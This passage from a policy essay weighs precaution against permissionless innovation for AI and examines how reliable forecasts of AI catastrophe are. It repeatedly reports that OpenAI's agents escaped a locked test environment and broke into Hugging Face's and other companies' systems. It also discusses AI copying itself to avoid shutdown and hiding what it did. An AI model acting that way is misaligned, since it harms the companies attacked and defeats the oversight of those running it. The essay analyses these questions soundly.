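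Some critics deny that the danger is realistic. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein wrote in November that there is "no risk superintelligence is coming" and that the real threat is the people who control the software. The Hugging Face attack is evidence against dismissing loss of control entirely, because a company's agents escaped a locked test environment and broke into other companies' systems. But the attack did little damage, and Amodei's inference from it to a catastrophe assumes that much more capable agents would behave as badly. The attack makes the danger credible enough for Gardiner's principle to apply, but does not show how likely the danger is. The principle therefore supports a narrow worldwide ban better than it supports a broad pause in one country.

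### Sunstein's objection

Strong precaution requires avoiding any possible serious harm. Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* that this rule forbids every option, including a ban on the technology, because inaction has risks too. If a regulator demands more tests of a medicine, for example, patients may die while they wait for it.

Sunstein thought the precautionary principle seems to give clear advice only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They mind losing what they have more than missing an equal gain. Many also think of nature as kind, so a new chemical frightens them more than the disease it would prevent. Sanders assumed that restriction was the safe choice when he told the Senate on 2 December that some people would call him an alarmist but that he would "rather be safe than sorry" (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*).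 Amodei argues that well-built AI is likely to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly, and if he is right, stopping its development is also dangerous.

Sunstein did not object to weak versions of the principle, such as Rio's. His objection is also much weaker against a principle that covers only catastrophes, because most options carry some risk but few could end civilisation. He himself proposed an Anti-Catastrophe Principle for the worst dangers when nobody can assign them probabilities, though he still wanted governments to consider what a precaution costs. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), Daniel Steel added a consistency test, under which a version of the principle may not recommend a precaution that it would also forbid by the same standard of evidence. If the evidence that a pause in AI would lead to a catastrophe were as good as the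 evidence that continuing would, a principle that passed Steel's test could not recommend the pause. Someone who opposes a pause on these grounds therefore has to describe a realistic catastrophe that it would cause, and slower economic growth would not qualify.

### The cost of delay

Delay can still kill a great many people without causing a catastrophe of that kind. Nick Bostrom argued in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that developing superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette, since everyone now alive will eventually die.

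The break-even formula shows roughly how much this matters. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, and a restriction would delay this by five years, so that 30 million people die who would have been saved. Suppose the restriction would also halve the chance of an extinction that kills 8 billion people. It would then save more lives than it loses if the chance of extinction is above 30 million divided by 4 billion, or 0.75%. Advisers who put the danger at 2% and 12% would both support it. If AI could prevent every death, the delay would lead to 300 million deaths and the threshold would rise to 7.5%, so the two advisers would disagree.

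These figures count lives but not the years each person would have left. Much longer lifespans would strengthen Bostrom's case, while counting future generations would weaken it. The calculation also assumes that the benefits eventually arrive. If they depend on superintelligence, a permanent ban could prevent them forever, which is a reason to prefer a ban that can be lifted, such as the one in the 2025 Statement. The Statement's supporters can reply that patients lose everything if the surgery kills them, and that these patients have not yet had a chance to refuse it.

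### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Precaution can also threaten democracy. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a single black ball would destroy the civilisation that drew it. He asked what would have happened if people could make nuclear weapons from sand and a microwave oven. Among billions of people, a few would want to destroy a city, and no police force could watch every kitchen. His hypothesis is that, if technology keeps advancing, it will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless the world becomes far better at policing individuals and at making states cooperate. He defined devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world economic output for over a decade.

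Bostrom illustrated the remedy with a "high-tech panopticon". Everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones, software would scan the recordings, and officials would intervene when something looked suspicious. He did not recommend building this now, and he acknowledged that it could make tyranny easier to establish and harder to overthrow. But if precaution means doing whatever would prevent the worst outcome, it seems to require the tags. Citizens under constant surveillance would find it hard to organise against the officials watching them, so they might be unable to take back power they had granted only temporarily.

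A consistent principle does not have to lead to this conclusion, because a permanent worldwide tyranny is also a realistic and unacceptable outcome, and it must count against the surveillance just as extinction counts against the invention. A restriction also does not always require watching everyone. Making the material for nuclear weapons takes large and conspicuous equipment, so inspectors can look for weapons programmes at uranium plants and reactors without entering people's homes. Training a frontier AI system currently takes large data centres that few organisations can afford, so a government could enforce a limit by monitoring those sites. If an ordinary computer could train an equally capable system, enforcement would have to reach into offices and homes. Someone who fears surveillance may therefore have a reason to restrict the technology early, while there are still few places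 to inspect.

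## The case against restricting a technology on unproven forecasts

Opponents of early restriction usually accept that governments may limit what people do to prevent harm, but they deny that a disputed forecast is a good enough reason. Some argue that a government that takes away freedom owes people an explanation they could accept. Others think competition and trial and error would steer a technology better than officials or voters would.

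### Reasons a government owes the people it restricts

In July 2024, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the argument from legitimacy in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology. They started from a version of public justification, the requirement David Estlund used against rule by experts. They wrote that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit freedom "based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". On their argument, an official who acts on a forecast must be able to explain it to the public, which is possible only if the forecaster has explained it first. Someone betting on a horse race, by contrast, can follow a tip without knowing how the tipster arrived at the odds.

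Narayanan and Kapoor then examined the basis for estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Insurers can justify their prices with records of past accidents, and astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids using physics and a count of smaller impacts. Forecasters of extinction from AI, they argued, have neither comparable events nor a tested theory, so their figures are guesses. If two people announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, nobody would believe them without asking for evidence. Governments therefore should not restrict AI development because of such estimates.

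The essay gives the example of a ban on open models, which anyone can download and modify. An official would have to explain to the people and companies who benefit from these models why they should give them up because of a speculative danger. The essay does not object to forecasting as research, or to companies using forecasts in their own decisions. It also accepts that a better method could one day make extinction estimates fit for policy.

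Someone can agree that the estimates are guesswork and still dispute what governments owe people. John Rawls held in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that citizens arguing about constitutional questions and matters of basic justice should rely on common sense and uncontroversial science. Limits on training AI models may not be among those questions. If the rule covered every law, it would forbid a lot of ordinary regulation, such as the ban on selling new medicines before testing them, because some reasonable people think adults should be free to take untested drugs. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that regulators have a good explanation for requiring tests, because most drugs that enter human trials fail. Regulators of a new technology seldom have such a record, so on this view they would often have to wait for one.

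### Who has to prove what

Forecasters may underestimate a danger as well as exaggerate it. In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor set underestimation aside because they think the burden of evidence falls on people who want to restrict freedom. In their view, those people must justify their estimates and answer the charge that these are too high, while people who would leave AI alone do not have to prove that the risk is low.

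The Wingspread Statement put the burden of proof on a technology's proponents rather than on those who want to restrict it. This choice matters most when neither side can prove its case. If the advisers who estimate 2% and 12% cannot justify their figures, the government would permit the technology under Narayanan and Kapoor's rule but not under Wingspread's.

Narayanan and Kapoor also claimed that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader of the essay asked how they could know this if forecasts are so unreliable. The objection is good because nobody has a record of past cases to support that claim either. They could drop the claim and keep their rule about the burden of evidence. But the rule only explains why the government may not act on someone's fear of a 12% risk, and gives that person no reason to think the danger is small.

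Narayanan and Kapoor still wanted governments to act, and recommended measures that are worth having even if the risk is negligible, such as protecting employees who report dangerous practices. The reader agreed, but thought policies should also help if the risk turns out to be high.

### Enormous losses and tiny probabilities

Blaise Pascal argued that believing in God is rational however unlikely God's existence is, because the possible reward is infinite. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that some arguments about extinction rely on the same reasoning, in which a large enough loss justifies a restriction at almost any probability.

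The earlier example of a five-year delay to medical advances shows how this happens. If only people alive today count, the restriction prevented more deaths than it caused as long as the chance of extinction was above 0.75%. If the ten trillion people who might live over the next 100,000 years count equally, the threshold falls to about six in a million. If humanity could last a billion years at its present size, it falls to about six in ten billion. No evidence could distinguish a risk that small from zero, so the restriction would be justified whatever researchers found. The same arithmetic can support the opposite policy, since a ban has some tiny chance of leaving humanity without a technology it needs to survive.

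This is a strong objection to deciding the question by how many people might live in the future, but many of the disputed estimates are not tiny. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a 2022 forecasting tournament in which the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. The median among superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, was 0.38%. The 0.75% threshold falls between the two, so the disagreement matters even to someone who gives future people no weight. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a 1% risk to billions of lives would seem to justify drastic measures, but they answer that nobody has shown where the 1% comes from. This is their earlier argument about missing methods, and it does not depend on the Pascal objection.

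### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform the economy over decades because businesses need time to build products and change how people work. Narayanan still included existential threats among the "valid things to worry about" in a 2026 Persuasion interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*.

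The 2025 essay calls a risk speculative if the true risk may be zero and further research could settle the matter. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid 2024 YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Its course was already set, and more measurements showed that it would miss. A 10% forecast of nuclear war is different, because no measurement can reveal what governments have yet to decide. The essay puts catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes disaster by pursuing aims its makers did not intend, in the same class as the asteroid. This is a reason to do more research before restricting anything, but only if there is time to finish it, as there was with the asteroid, which was seven years away.

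Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that protecting people against one future can make another more dangerous. Allowing only a few companies to build powerful AI might help contain a superintelligence, but it would give those companies more power over everyone else. Releasing open models would spread that power, but might let a superintelligence escape control. They want governments to choose policies that do no harm if the assumptions behind them are wrong, and to invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. However, they also recommend cautiously promoting open models, a policy they acknowledge could be disastrous if they are wrong about superintelligence. They respond that governments should be ready to change course, but nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it.

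The journalist Derek Thompson accepted much of their economic argument but not their view of the risks. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, asked whether AI is normal and concluded that it is not, partly because even its developers cannot foresee what it will be able to do. He thought this could justify "extraordinary" regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor replied the same month in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, where they named three features that make an intervention extraordinary:

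- It restricts people because of harm that has not yet happened.
- It restricts people who would not be directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse.
- It bypasses normal government, for example through an emergency order.

They do not rule out measures with any of these features, but think a measure needs a stronger justification the more of them it has. By this test, the bill to ban superintelligence that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced is less extraordinary than it looks. It restricts developers before any catastrophe, but Congress would have to pass it in the normal way, and a developer whose system escaped control would be directly responsible. However, the ban is permanent and backed by prison terms, so the test seems to need to cover the severity of a restriction too.

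Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that restrictions on AI would last. Countries have been able to limit the spread of nuclear weapons because enriched uranium is hard to get, but the techniques for building AI are widely known. They estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by only a few months. To keep dangerous capabilities out of reach, a government would have to license more and more models and perhaps restrict researchers' travel. They point out that the American government once restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. It later gave up most of these controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

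The encryption example is easy to choose in hindsight, and they acknowledge that Americans accepted wider surveillance after terrorists began using dynamite. The comparison with uranium is also incomplete, since inspectors can find the data centres that train the most capable systems. A government can therefore control who builds the next frontier model more easily than who has a copy of last year's. This helps if the main fear is losing control of a new system, but much less if it is criminals misusing an old one.

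### Permissionless innovation and the market

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, has defended a more general rule for new technologies, which he calls permissionless innovation. People may build and sell new things without asking anyone first, and the law deals with problems as they appear. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), he compared this default to a green light and the precautionary principle to a red one. He regards permissionless innovation as a form of freedom, but he also argues in *Permissionless Innovation* that making innovators seek approval leads to fewer and worse services, higher prices and slower growth.

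As R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* summarises the rule, experiments should go ahead unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and targeted laws should deal with specific abuses. Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* describes Thierer's approach to AI, in which the government would enforce existing laws and help the industry regulate itself through non-binding standards. Winter and Bullock don't think this is enough, but they agree that strict precaution could drive developers to countries with less oversight. They also point out that a principle based on uncertainty about the danger gives little guidance on what to regulate.

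Trial and error has a good record with products whose faults injure some people but let others learn from them. It works only if people survive the errors and can correct them, which supporters of precaution doubt. In Harvard Magazine's *Treat AI Like a New Species, Harvard Scientist Says*, Joshua Joseph of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center explains that to shut down an AI agent that nobody controls, someone would have to trace the harm to the agent, find the hardware it runs on, and have the power to switch that hardware off. If the agent had copied itself to several countries, no single government could do this. Thierer's exception for concrete, near-term threats offers little protection here, because a remedy might no longer work by the time the threat was concrete and near.

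A November 2026 column in Townhall, a conservative American website, argued against putting technological change to a vote. Anderson Cooper of CBS News had asked Amodei who elected him and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to transform society, and Amodei answered that no one had. The column argued that no one should have. A society that voted on every advance would probably stop advancing, it said, because fear outweighs everything else and few people can imagine what does not yet exist. According to the column, customers already steer technology by what they buy, which may differ from what they tell pollsters, and competition limits the power of company owners. Elections let people consent to power and remove it, but the column argued that "legitimacy and competence are different things" and that an economy needs competence.

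The column gives no evidence that fearful voters would block most advances. Its argument is more persuasive for products whose risks fall on the buyer. People who never use AI could still die in an AI disaster, and they cannot object by ceasing to buy it. Someone who does use it may be frightened and keep paying, because one customer's refusal would not stop the technology. The market also does not punish every bad risk in proportion to the harm. A company worth $1 trillion would lose everything in an accident that did $1 trillion of damage, and would lose the same amount in one that ended civilisation. The column also says that democracy should decide who holds power and how far that power extends. Amodei was uneasy about a few companies making decisions for everyone, so by the column's own rule Cooper's question should have had a democratic answer.

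### The American government's reasons

Donald Trump's administration has given economic and strategic reasons for opposing restrictions. In January 2025 Trump revoked Joe Biden's order on AI safety and told officials to remove barriers to American innovation. The following month Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 described a race for global dominance, in which the country with the largest AI industry would set the world's standards and gain economic and military advantages. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, arguing that fifty sets of rules would burden companies, especially small ones.

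The complaint about fifty sets of rules supports having one national law as much as having none. The strategic reason also relies on a forecast that China would overtake the United States if American companies slowed down, and by Narayanan and Kapoor's standard, its supporters should explain how they know this. But the administration was not using the forecast to justify restricting anyone, so the heavier burden of proof that Narayanan and Kapoor place on people who want restrictions would not apply.

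Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported in July 2026 that the administration had made OpenAI and Anthropic limit their models' cybersecurity abilities as a condition of release. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face that month, Hugging Face could not use those models to defend itself and turned to Chinese ones. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's warning that restrictions can deprive defenders of useful tools, though it is a single case. They also object to the designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, which they see as a worrying example of government control over AI companies.

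### Risks that nobody agreed to

Public justification protects people from coercion by the state, but a government that permits a dangerous technology leaves its citizens exposed to a risk they did not agree to. Even John Stuart Mill, who valued liberty highly, thought it did not protect activities that pose a definite risk of damage to others. Supporters of restriction can say that AI poses such a risk, and opponents can reply that the risk is a guess and therefore not definite.

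Permitting a technology can also involve coercion. If protesters block the gates of a data centre because they think the work inside might kill them, the police will remove them. The government is then using force based on a belief that the work is safe enough, which reasonable people also reject. If officials may not act on a 12% risk estimate because nobody can justify it, they need some other reason to tell the protesters that the risk is acceptable.

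Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that ordinary life would be impossible if every risk needed everyone's consent. Drivers endanger pedestrians who never agreed to it, but a government can justify allowing driving by pointing to accident records and making drivers carry insurance. Without such records, it has to presume that an activity is safe enough until somebody produces evidence against it. This presumption is sensible for a new kitchen appliance, since a fault would hurt a limited number of people and the maker could compensate them. It is much weaker when the possible harm is extinction, because nobody could correct the mistake. Restrictions can also expose people to dangers they have not agreed to. If only a few companies or officials controlled AI, they might abuse that power, and Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about this than about machines escaping control.

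### What the incidents of 2026 changed

In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor imagined telling a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. They argued that if it stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before trusting it with anything important. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so this kind of screening came too late to prevent the attack.

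In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published in September 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they had paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how fast AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity. They now see an urgent need for new policies. They think companies should be liable for what their agents do, and that standards for how AI companies are run should be one of the main ways to set the pace of frontier AI development. They argue that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but that controlling more capable agents will require further research.

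Narayanan and Kapoor have not withdrawn their 2024 argument, and still count that essay among their foundational ones in *At a glance*, a list of their most important essays. The attack supplies part of what the essay found missing. It shows that agents given an ordinary goal may break into other people's computers to achieve it, and investigators can count how often this happens. But it gives no comparable case from which to calculate the chance of extinction. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) objects even to calling the agents "rogue", because the word treats software as a person and obscures important issues.

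A government can still justify some restrictions with this evidence alone. It can require companies to secure their test environments and let outsiders inspect them because a break-in has already happened, and a company would struggle to call that a controversial belief. The burden would also fall on the companies whose agents might do the damage. Stopping all work on more capable systems is harder to justify this way, because the government would have to infer the risk of a catastrophe from a minor attack.

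Regulating only on the evidence of past incidents is reasonable if harm grows in small steps, so that each failure gives warning of the next. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this, and point out that the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done. But expecting later failures to be small and visible too is itself a forecast, and one early incident is little evidence for it.

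## How far forecasts of catastrophe can be trusted

Whether a government restricts AI or leaves it alone, it acts on some view of how likely a catastrophe is. Forecasters can estimate that likelihood by counting similar past events, by calculating from a model that has passed tests, or by relying on judgment. Nearly all published estimates for AI catastrophe rely on judgment, so it matters whether anyone can tell which forecasters have good judgment.

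### Frequencies, models and judgment

Car insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accident records of similar drivers, known as a reference class. Different classes give slightly different estimates, but they are close enough for setting a premium. It is harder to choose a class for political events. In 2015 no country had left the euro, but the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who led the research on superforecasters, pointed out that a Greek exit could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency, all of which had happened before.

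Forecasters have tried comparing human extinction from AI with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. In their 2024 essay for AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these comparisons shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Asteroid impacts are a better case, because astronomers can combine a count with a model. Nobody has observed an impact large enough to threaten civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and know how much rarer impacts get as their energy rises. Suppose each tenfold rise in energy made impacts eight times rarer. If impacts of a certain size came once a decade, those with a thousand times the energy would come once every 512 decades (8 × 8 × 8), or about 5,000 years. Scientists can also use data from nuclear weapons tests to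 help work out how large an impact would have to be to raise enough dust to darken the sky and ruin harvests. The forecast is the frequency of impacts above that size.

Even a good model may be wrong, and Nick Bostrom has argued that when the estimated risk is tiny, this possibility often accounts for most of the overall risk. Suppose a model puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a 1% chance that the model is badly mistaken and the chance of disaster is really 1%. The overall risk is then about one in 10,000, almost all of it from the possible mistake. Someone has to judge how likely the model is to be wrong, because that can't be calculated from the model itself. Anyone who gives a new technology a one-in-a-million chance of disaster should worry about this too.

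AI has no comparable model. Some researchers have estimated how much computing a human-level system would need by assuming that it must do as many calculations as a brain. At best this helps predict when such a system might arrive, not whether people could control it. A reader who commented on the essay pointed out that AI also has no clear case of doing nothing about safety, because companies already try to make their systems controllable in order to sell them. Astronomers, by contrast, can calculate the risk from asteroids as if nobody would try to deflect one, and climate scientists can assume that nobody tries to cut emissions.

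Forecasters who have neither data on how often an event happens nor a model of it can still point to their track record. If someone's past judgments about elections and wars were accurate, it is reasonable to listen to their next one even without a full explanation. But it is hard to find a track record that bears on extinction.

### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Rose Hadshar and the institute report that 169 people took part, about half of them superforecasters and the rest experts. The participants refined their forecasts in teams over four stages, and the institute gave prizes for good written explanations.

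Forecasters can't collect a reward for accuracy after an extinction. For dates after 2030, the institute therefore used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other experts and superforecasters will say. The idea is that careful people tend to approach the truth, so the best way to predict their answer is to look for the right one. The method did as well as ordinary scoring in some trials, including one on the effects of COVID-19 policies. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it works for extinction, because extra effort may not bring anyone closer to the truth when there is little evidence. Later forecasters might also stay close to the institute's published medians, so their estimates would converge even if no one had learned anything.

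The median forecasts for AI were:

| Event and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

Catastrophe meant that more than 10% of humanity would die within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people would be left. About 30 AI experts and 88 superforecasters answered the questions about both.

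In the earlier example, a restriction was worth its cost if the chance of harm was above 5%. The median forecast of catastrophe by 2100 was above that threshold among AI experts and below it among superforecasters, so the typical expert would have supported the restriction and the typical superforecaster would have opposed it. A real threshold could be much lower, because the example assumed a loss of $1,000 billion, while a catastrophe on this scale would kill some 800 million people.

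The medians also don't show how widely the members of each group disagreed. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less, which is below the superforecasters' median. A minister who asked a single AI expert for advice could have heard either view.

The superforecasters did take AI seriously. They put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4%, higher than for an AI catastrophe, but thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. When the institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risk, both groups gave AI the largest share. People whose estimates of a danger differ tenfold can still agree on where to spend extra money. That is easier than agreeing on a restriction, since a research grant takes little away from anyone else.

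People who were best at predicting other participants' answers tended to give lower probabilities of extinction. Among the top fifth of superforecasters by this measure, the median estimate for 2100 was 0.088%. Among the top fifth of AI experts, only five people, it was 0.24%. The lower estimates would deserve more weight if this skill carried over to predicting the future, but superforecasters outdid the experts only at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

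### Eight weeks of argument

Few people changed their minds during the tournament, so in April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants together for a longer exchange. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all experts. The institute found them through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and through the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on existential risk.

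Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, wrote forecasts, and argued online and on video calls. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the typical concerned participant spent 31. Each side learned to summarise the other's arguments well. The concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many of those who changed their estimates did not attribute the change to the arguments they had heard.

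This result is not unusual for an adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree work on a problem together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in such projects whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify.

The institute also asked the participants for questions that could be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates the most. One of the strongest was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find an AI system that could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said that such a demonstration would raise their estimates, and the concerned group would worry less if years passed without one. The institute calculated that even one of the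 best questions would close only about 5% of the gap on average, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between a typical pair from the two groups. It noted that the two sides would probably disagree less already if a single question could bring them together.

Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned group reasoned that less intelligent species have often died out after a more intelligent one arrived, as large mammals did on most continents after humans came. In effect, the two groups chose different reference classes, and counting past events cannot settle which class AI belongs to.

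The sceptics and the concerned group both thought there was about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at over 95% of economically relevant kinds of work. The sceptics saw a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years, and the concerned group saw a 40% chance. They differed much more on timing. The typical concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the typical sceptic in 2450. Someone who expects this in 2450 has time to wait for better evidence before restricting anything.

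*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) covers a wider range of speakers, using AI models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. Guests who disagreed about existential risk differed mainly over forecasts and over what causes what, and seldom over present facts. Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, and the reasons people give in public may not be the ones that persuaded them. But if the finding holds more widely, asking citizens to choose society's values would leave most of this dispute unresolved.

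### The estimates of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public repeatedly over three years. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports answers from May and June 2026. The panel considered the same kind of catastrophe as the tournament, the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance that AI would cause such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progressed slowly until 2030, and at 10% if it progressed so rapidly that by 2030 it matched or surpassed the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

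These figures again fall on either side of the example's 5% threshold, but here the difference comes from the speed of progress, which people will be able to observe. A legislature could plan for it now by passing rules that take effect only if AI reaches certain abilities. The figures should be read with some caution because the experts were comparing whole imagined worlds, in which rapid progress might come with careless companies or hostile governments. Slowing AI down would not necessarily remove those dangers.

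For a smaller disaster, the superforecasters were more pessimistic than the experts. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 was 70%, compared with 62% for the experts and 35% for the public. The low extinction estimates from the tournament therefore do not show that superforecasters dismiss danger from AI in general. All these answers predate the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July.

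What a survey answer means can also depend on how the question is framed. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, an earlier post about the panel, discussed a question that asked respondents to predict other people's answers. The institute revised its report after readers showed that it had misdescribed the results.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) reported much higher figures. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk. Assuming no new safeguards, they gave 18 of those risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or designing weapons. Assuming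 practical safeguards, they still gave every risk at least a 5% chance.

This study defines "catastrophe" much more broadly than the tournament did. Its definition includes more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or an intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the global collapse of democracy. A wave of AI-assisted fraud that cost more than $100 billion and killed nobody would qualify, but would fall far short of the tournament's definition. The study also reports means, while the tournament reported medians. If five experts answer 1%, 2%, 3%, 10% and 60%, the median is 3% but the mean is about 15%.

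The choice of experts probably raised the figures further. People who have made a career of studying a danger may well think it is larger than others do, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They invited people from their own database and asked participants to suggest colleagues, and 20% of the 826 people contacted in these two ways completed the survey. Other participants came through professional networks or put themselves forward on a public form. Participants needed two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions, and rated only the risks they said they knew about. However, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's public summary, lists a broad mix of participants, including risk managers from financial firms, staff of government safety institutes and policymakers.

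It would also be a mistake to combine the 18 estimates, because the risks overlap and the same event could count under several of them. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon, for example, would belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If the 18 dangers were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%, but that calculation doesn't work for overlapping risks. The researchers did not estimate the chance that at least one catastrophe would happen.

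Saeri and colleagues argue that many risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable and require action. That is reasonable if the 10% is roughly right. But they admit that their experts have no record of accurate forecasts and may estimate probabilities less reliably than trained forecasters.

### Why a good record may not reveal an inflated risk

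Trained forecasters have track records, but mostly for fairly common events. Narayanan and Kapoor used a thought experiment to show that these records are weak evidence of accuracy on rare events. Two people forecast large numbers of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. The accurate forecaster always gives the true probability. The cautious forecaster does the same but never goes below 1%. Their records would be almost identical, yet if the true chance of an event is one in a million, the cautious forecaster overstates it by a factor of ten thousand.

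Forecasting contests often use one of two scoring rules:

- Under logarithmic scoring, a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to what actually happened.
- Under Brier scoring, it is the square of the difference between her forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

Narayanan and Kapoor estimated that two forecasters, one accurate and one not, would each have to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts under logarithmic scoring, or a trillion under Brier scoring, before there was a 95% chance that the accurate one had the better score.

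The numbers are so large because the two forecasters differ on only 1% of events, and then by less than one percentage point. On those events, the accurate forecaster's logarithmic score is better by about 0.0025 on average, so the advantage across all events is only 0.000025. Brier scoring squares the errors, which makes small ones count for very little, and the advantage drops to about 0.0000003. Chance typically moves a single score by about 0.32. Averaging many scores reduces the effect of chance, but only in proportion to the square root of their number. Reducing 0.32 to 0.000025, a factor of 12,800, therefore takes 12,800² forecasts, or about 160 million. The same calculation for Brier scoring gives about 900 billion.

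These figures assume that the forecasters predict different events, so each has separate luck. If they predicted the same events, most of the luck would cancel out, and the accurate forecaster would probably pull ahead after roughly a hundred thousand forecasts under either rule. About a thousand of those would concern events with a true probability below 1%. The thought experiment therefore exaggerates how hard it is to compare two forecasters directly. But no contest has included anywhere near a thousand questions about events that rare, and accuracy on such questions might not carry over to forecasts of extinction.

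Logarithmic scoring penalizes understatement much more than overstatement. If an event happens, a forecast of one in a million scores −13.8, while a forecast of 1% scores −4.6. If it does not happen, the 1% forecast still scores −0.01, close to a perfect zero. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that unsure forecasters will lean towards the top of their range. For example, a forecaster who thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million does best by reporting the average, about 0.5%. But the break-even formula also needs the average, so a government that weighs costs against benefits would want this answer. It would mislead officials only if they took it to mean that the evidence clearly pointed to 0.5%.

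### Who makes the forecasts

If forecasters' records can't expose an inflated estimate, the views they held before they started forecasting matter more. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people often become AI researchers because they think AI will change the world, and then work among others who agree. Someone who believes a technology is that powerful may reasonably think it could also do terrible harm. They add that a high estimate of doom has become a sign of commitment in the AI safety community. They think the forecasting community also attracts people who worry about AI, because it overlaps with effective altruism.

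Selection clearly affected some of the figures. The concerned group in the adversarial collaboration came from a network that had long worried about AI, so its 20% estimate doesn't represent the views of AI experts in general. The institute reasonably chose this group because it wanted to study the group's disagreement with the sceptics. Selection can push estimates up if people who think AI is mostly hype don't volunteer for a months-long exercise about it. It can also push them down, because people who build AI may have chosen the work expecting it to go well.

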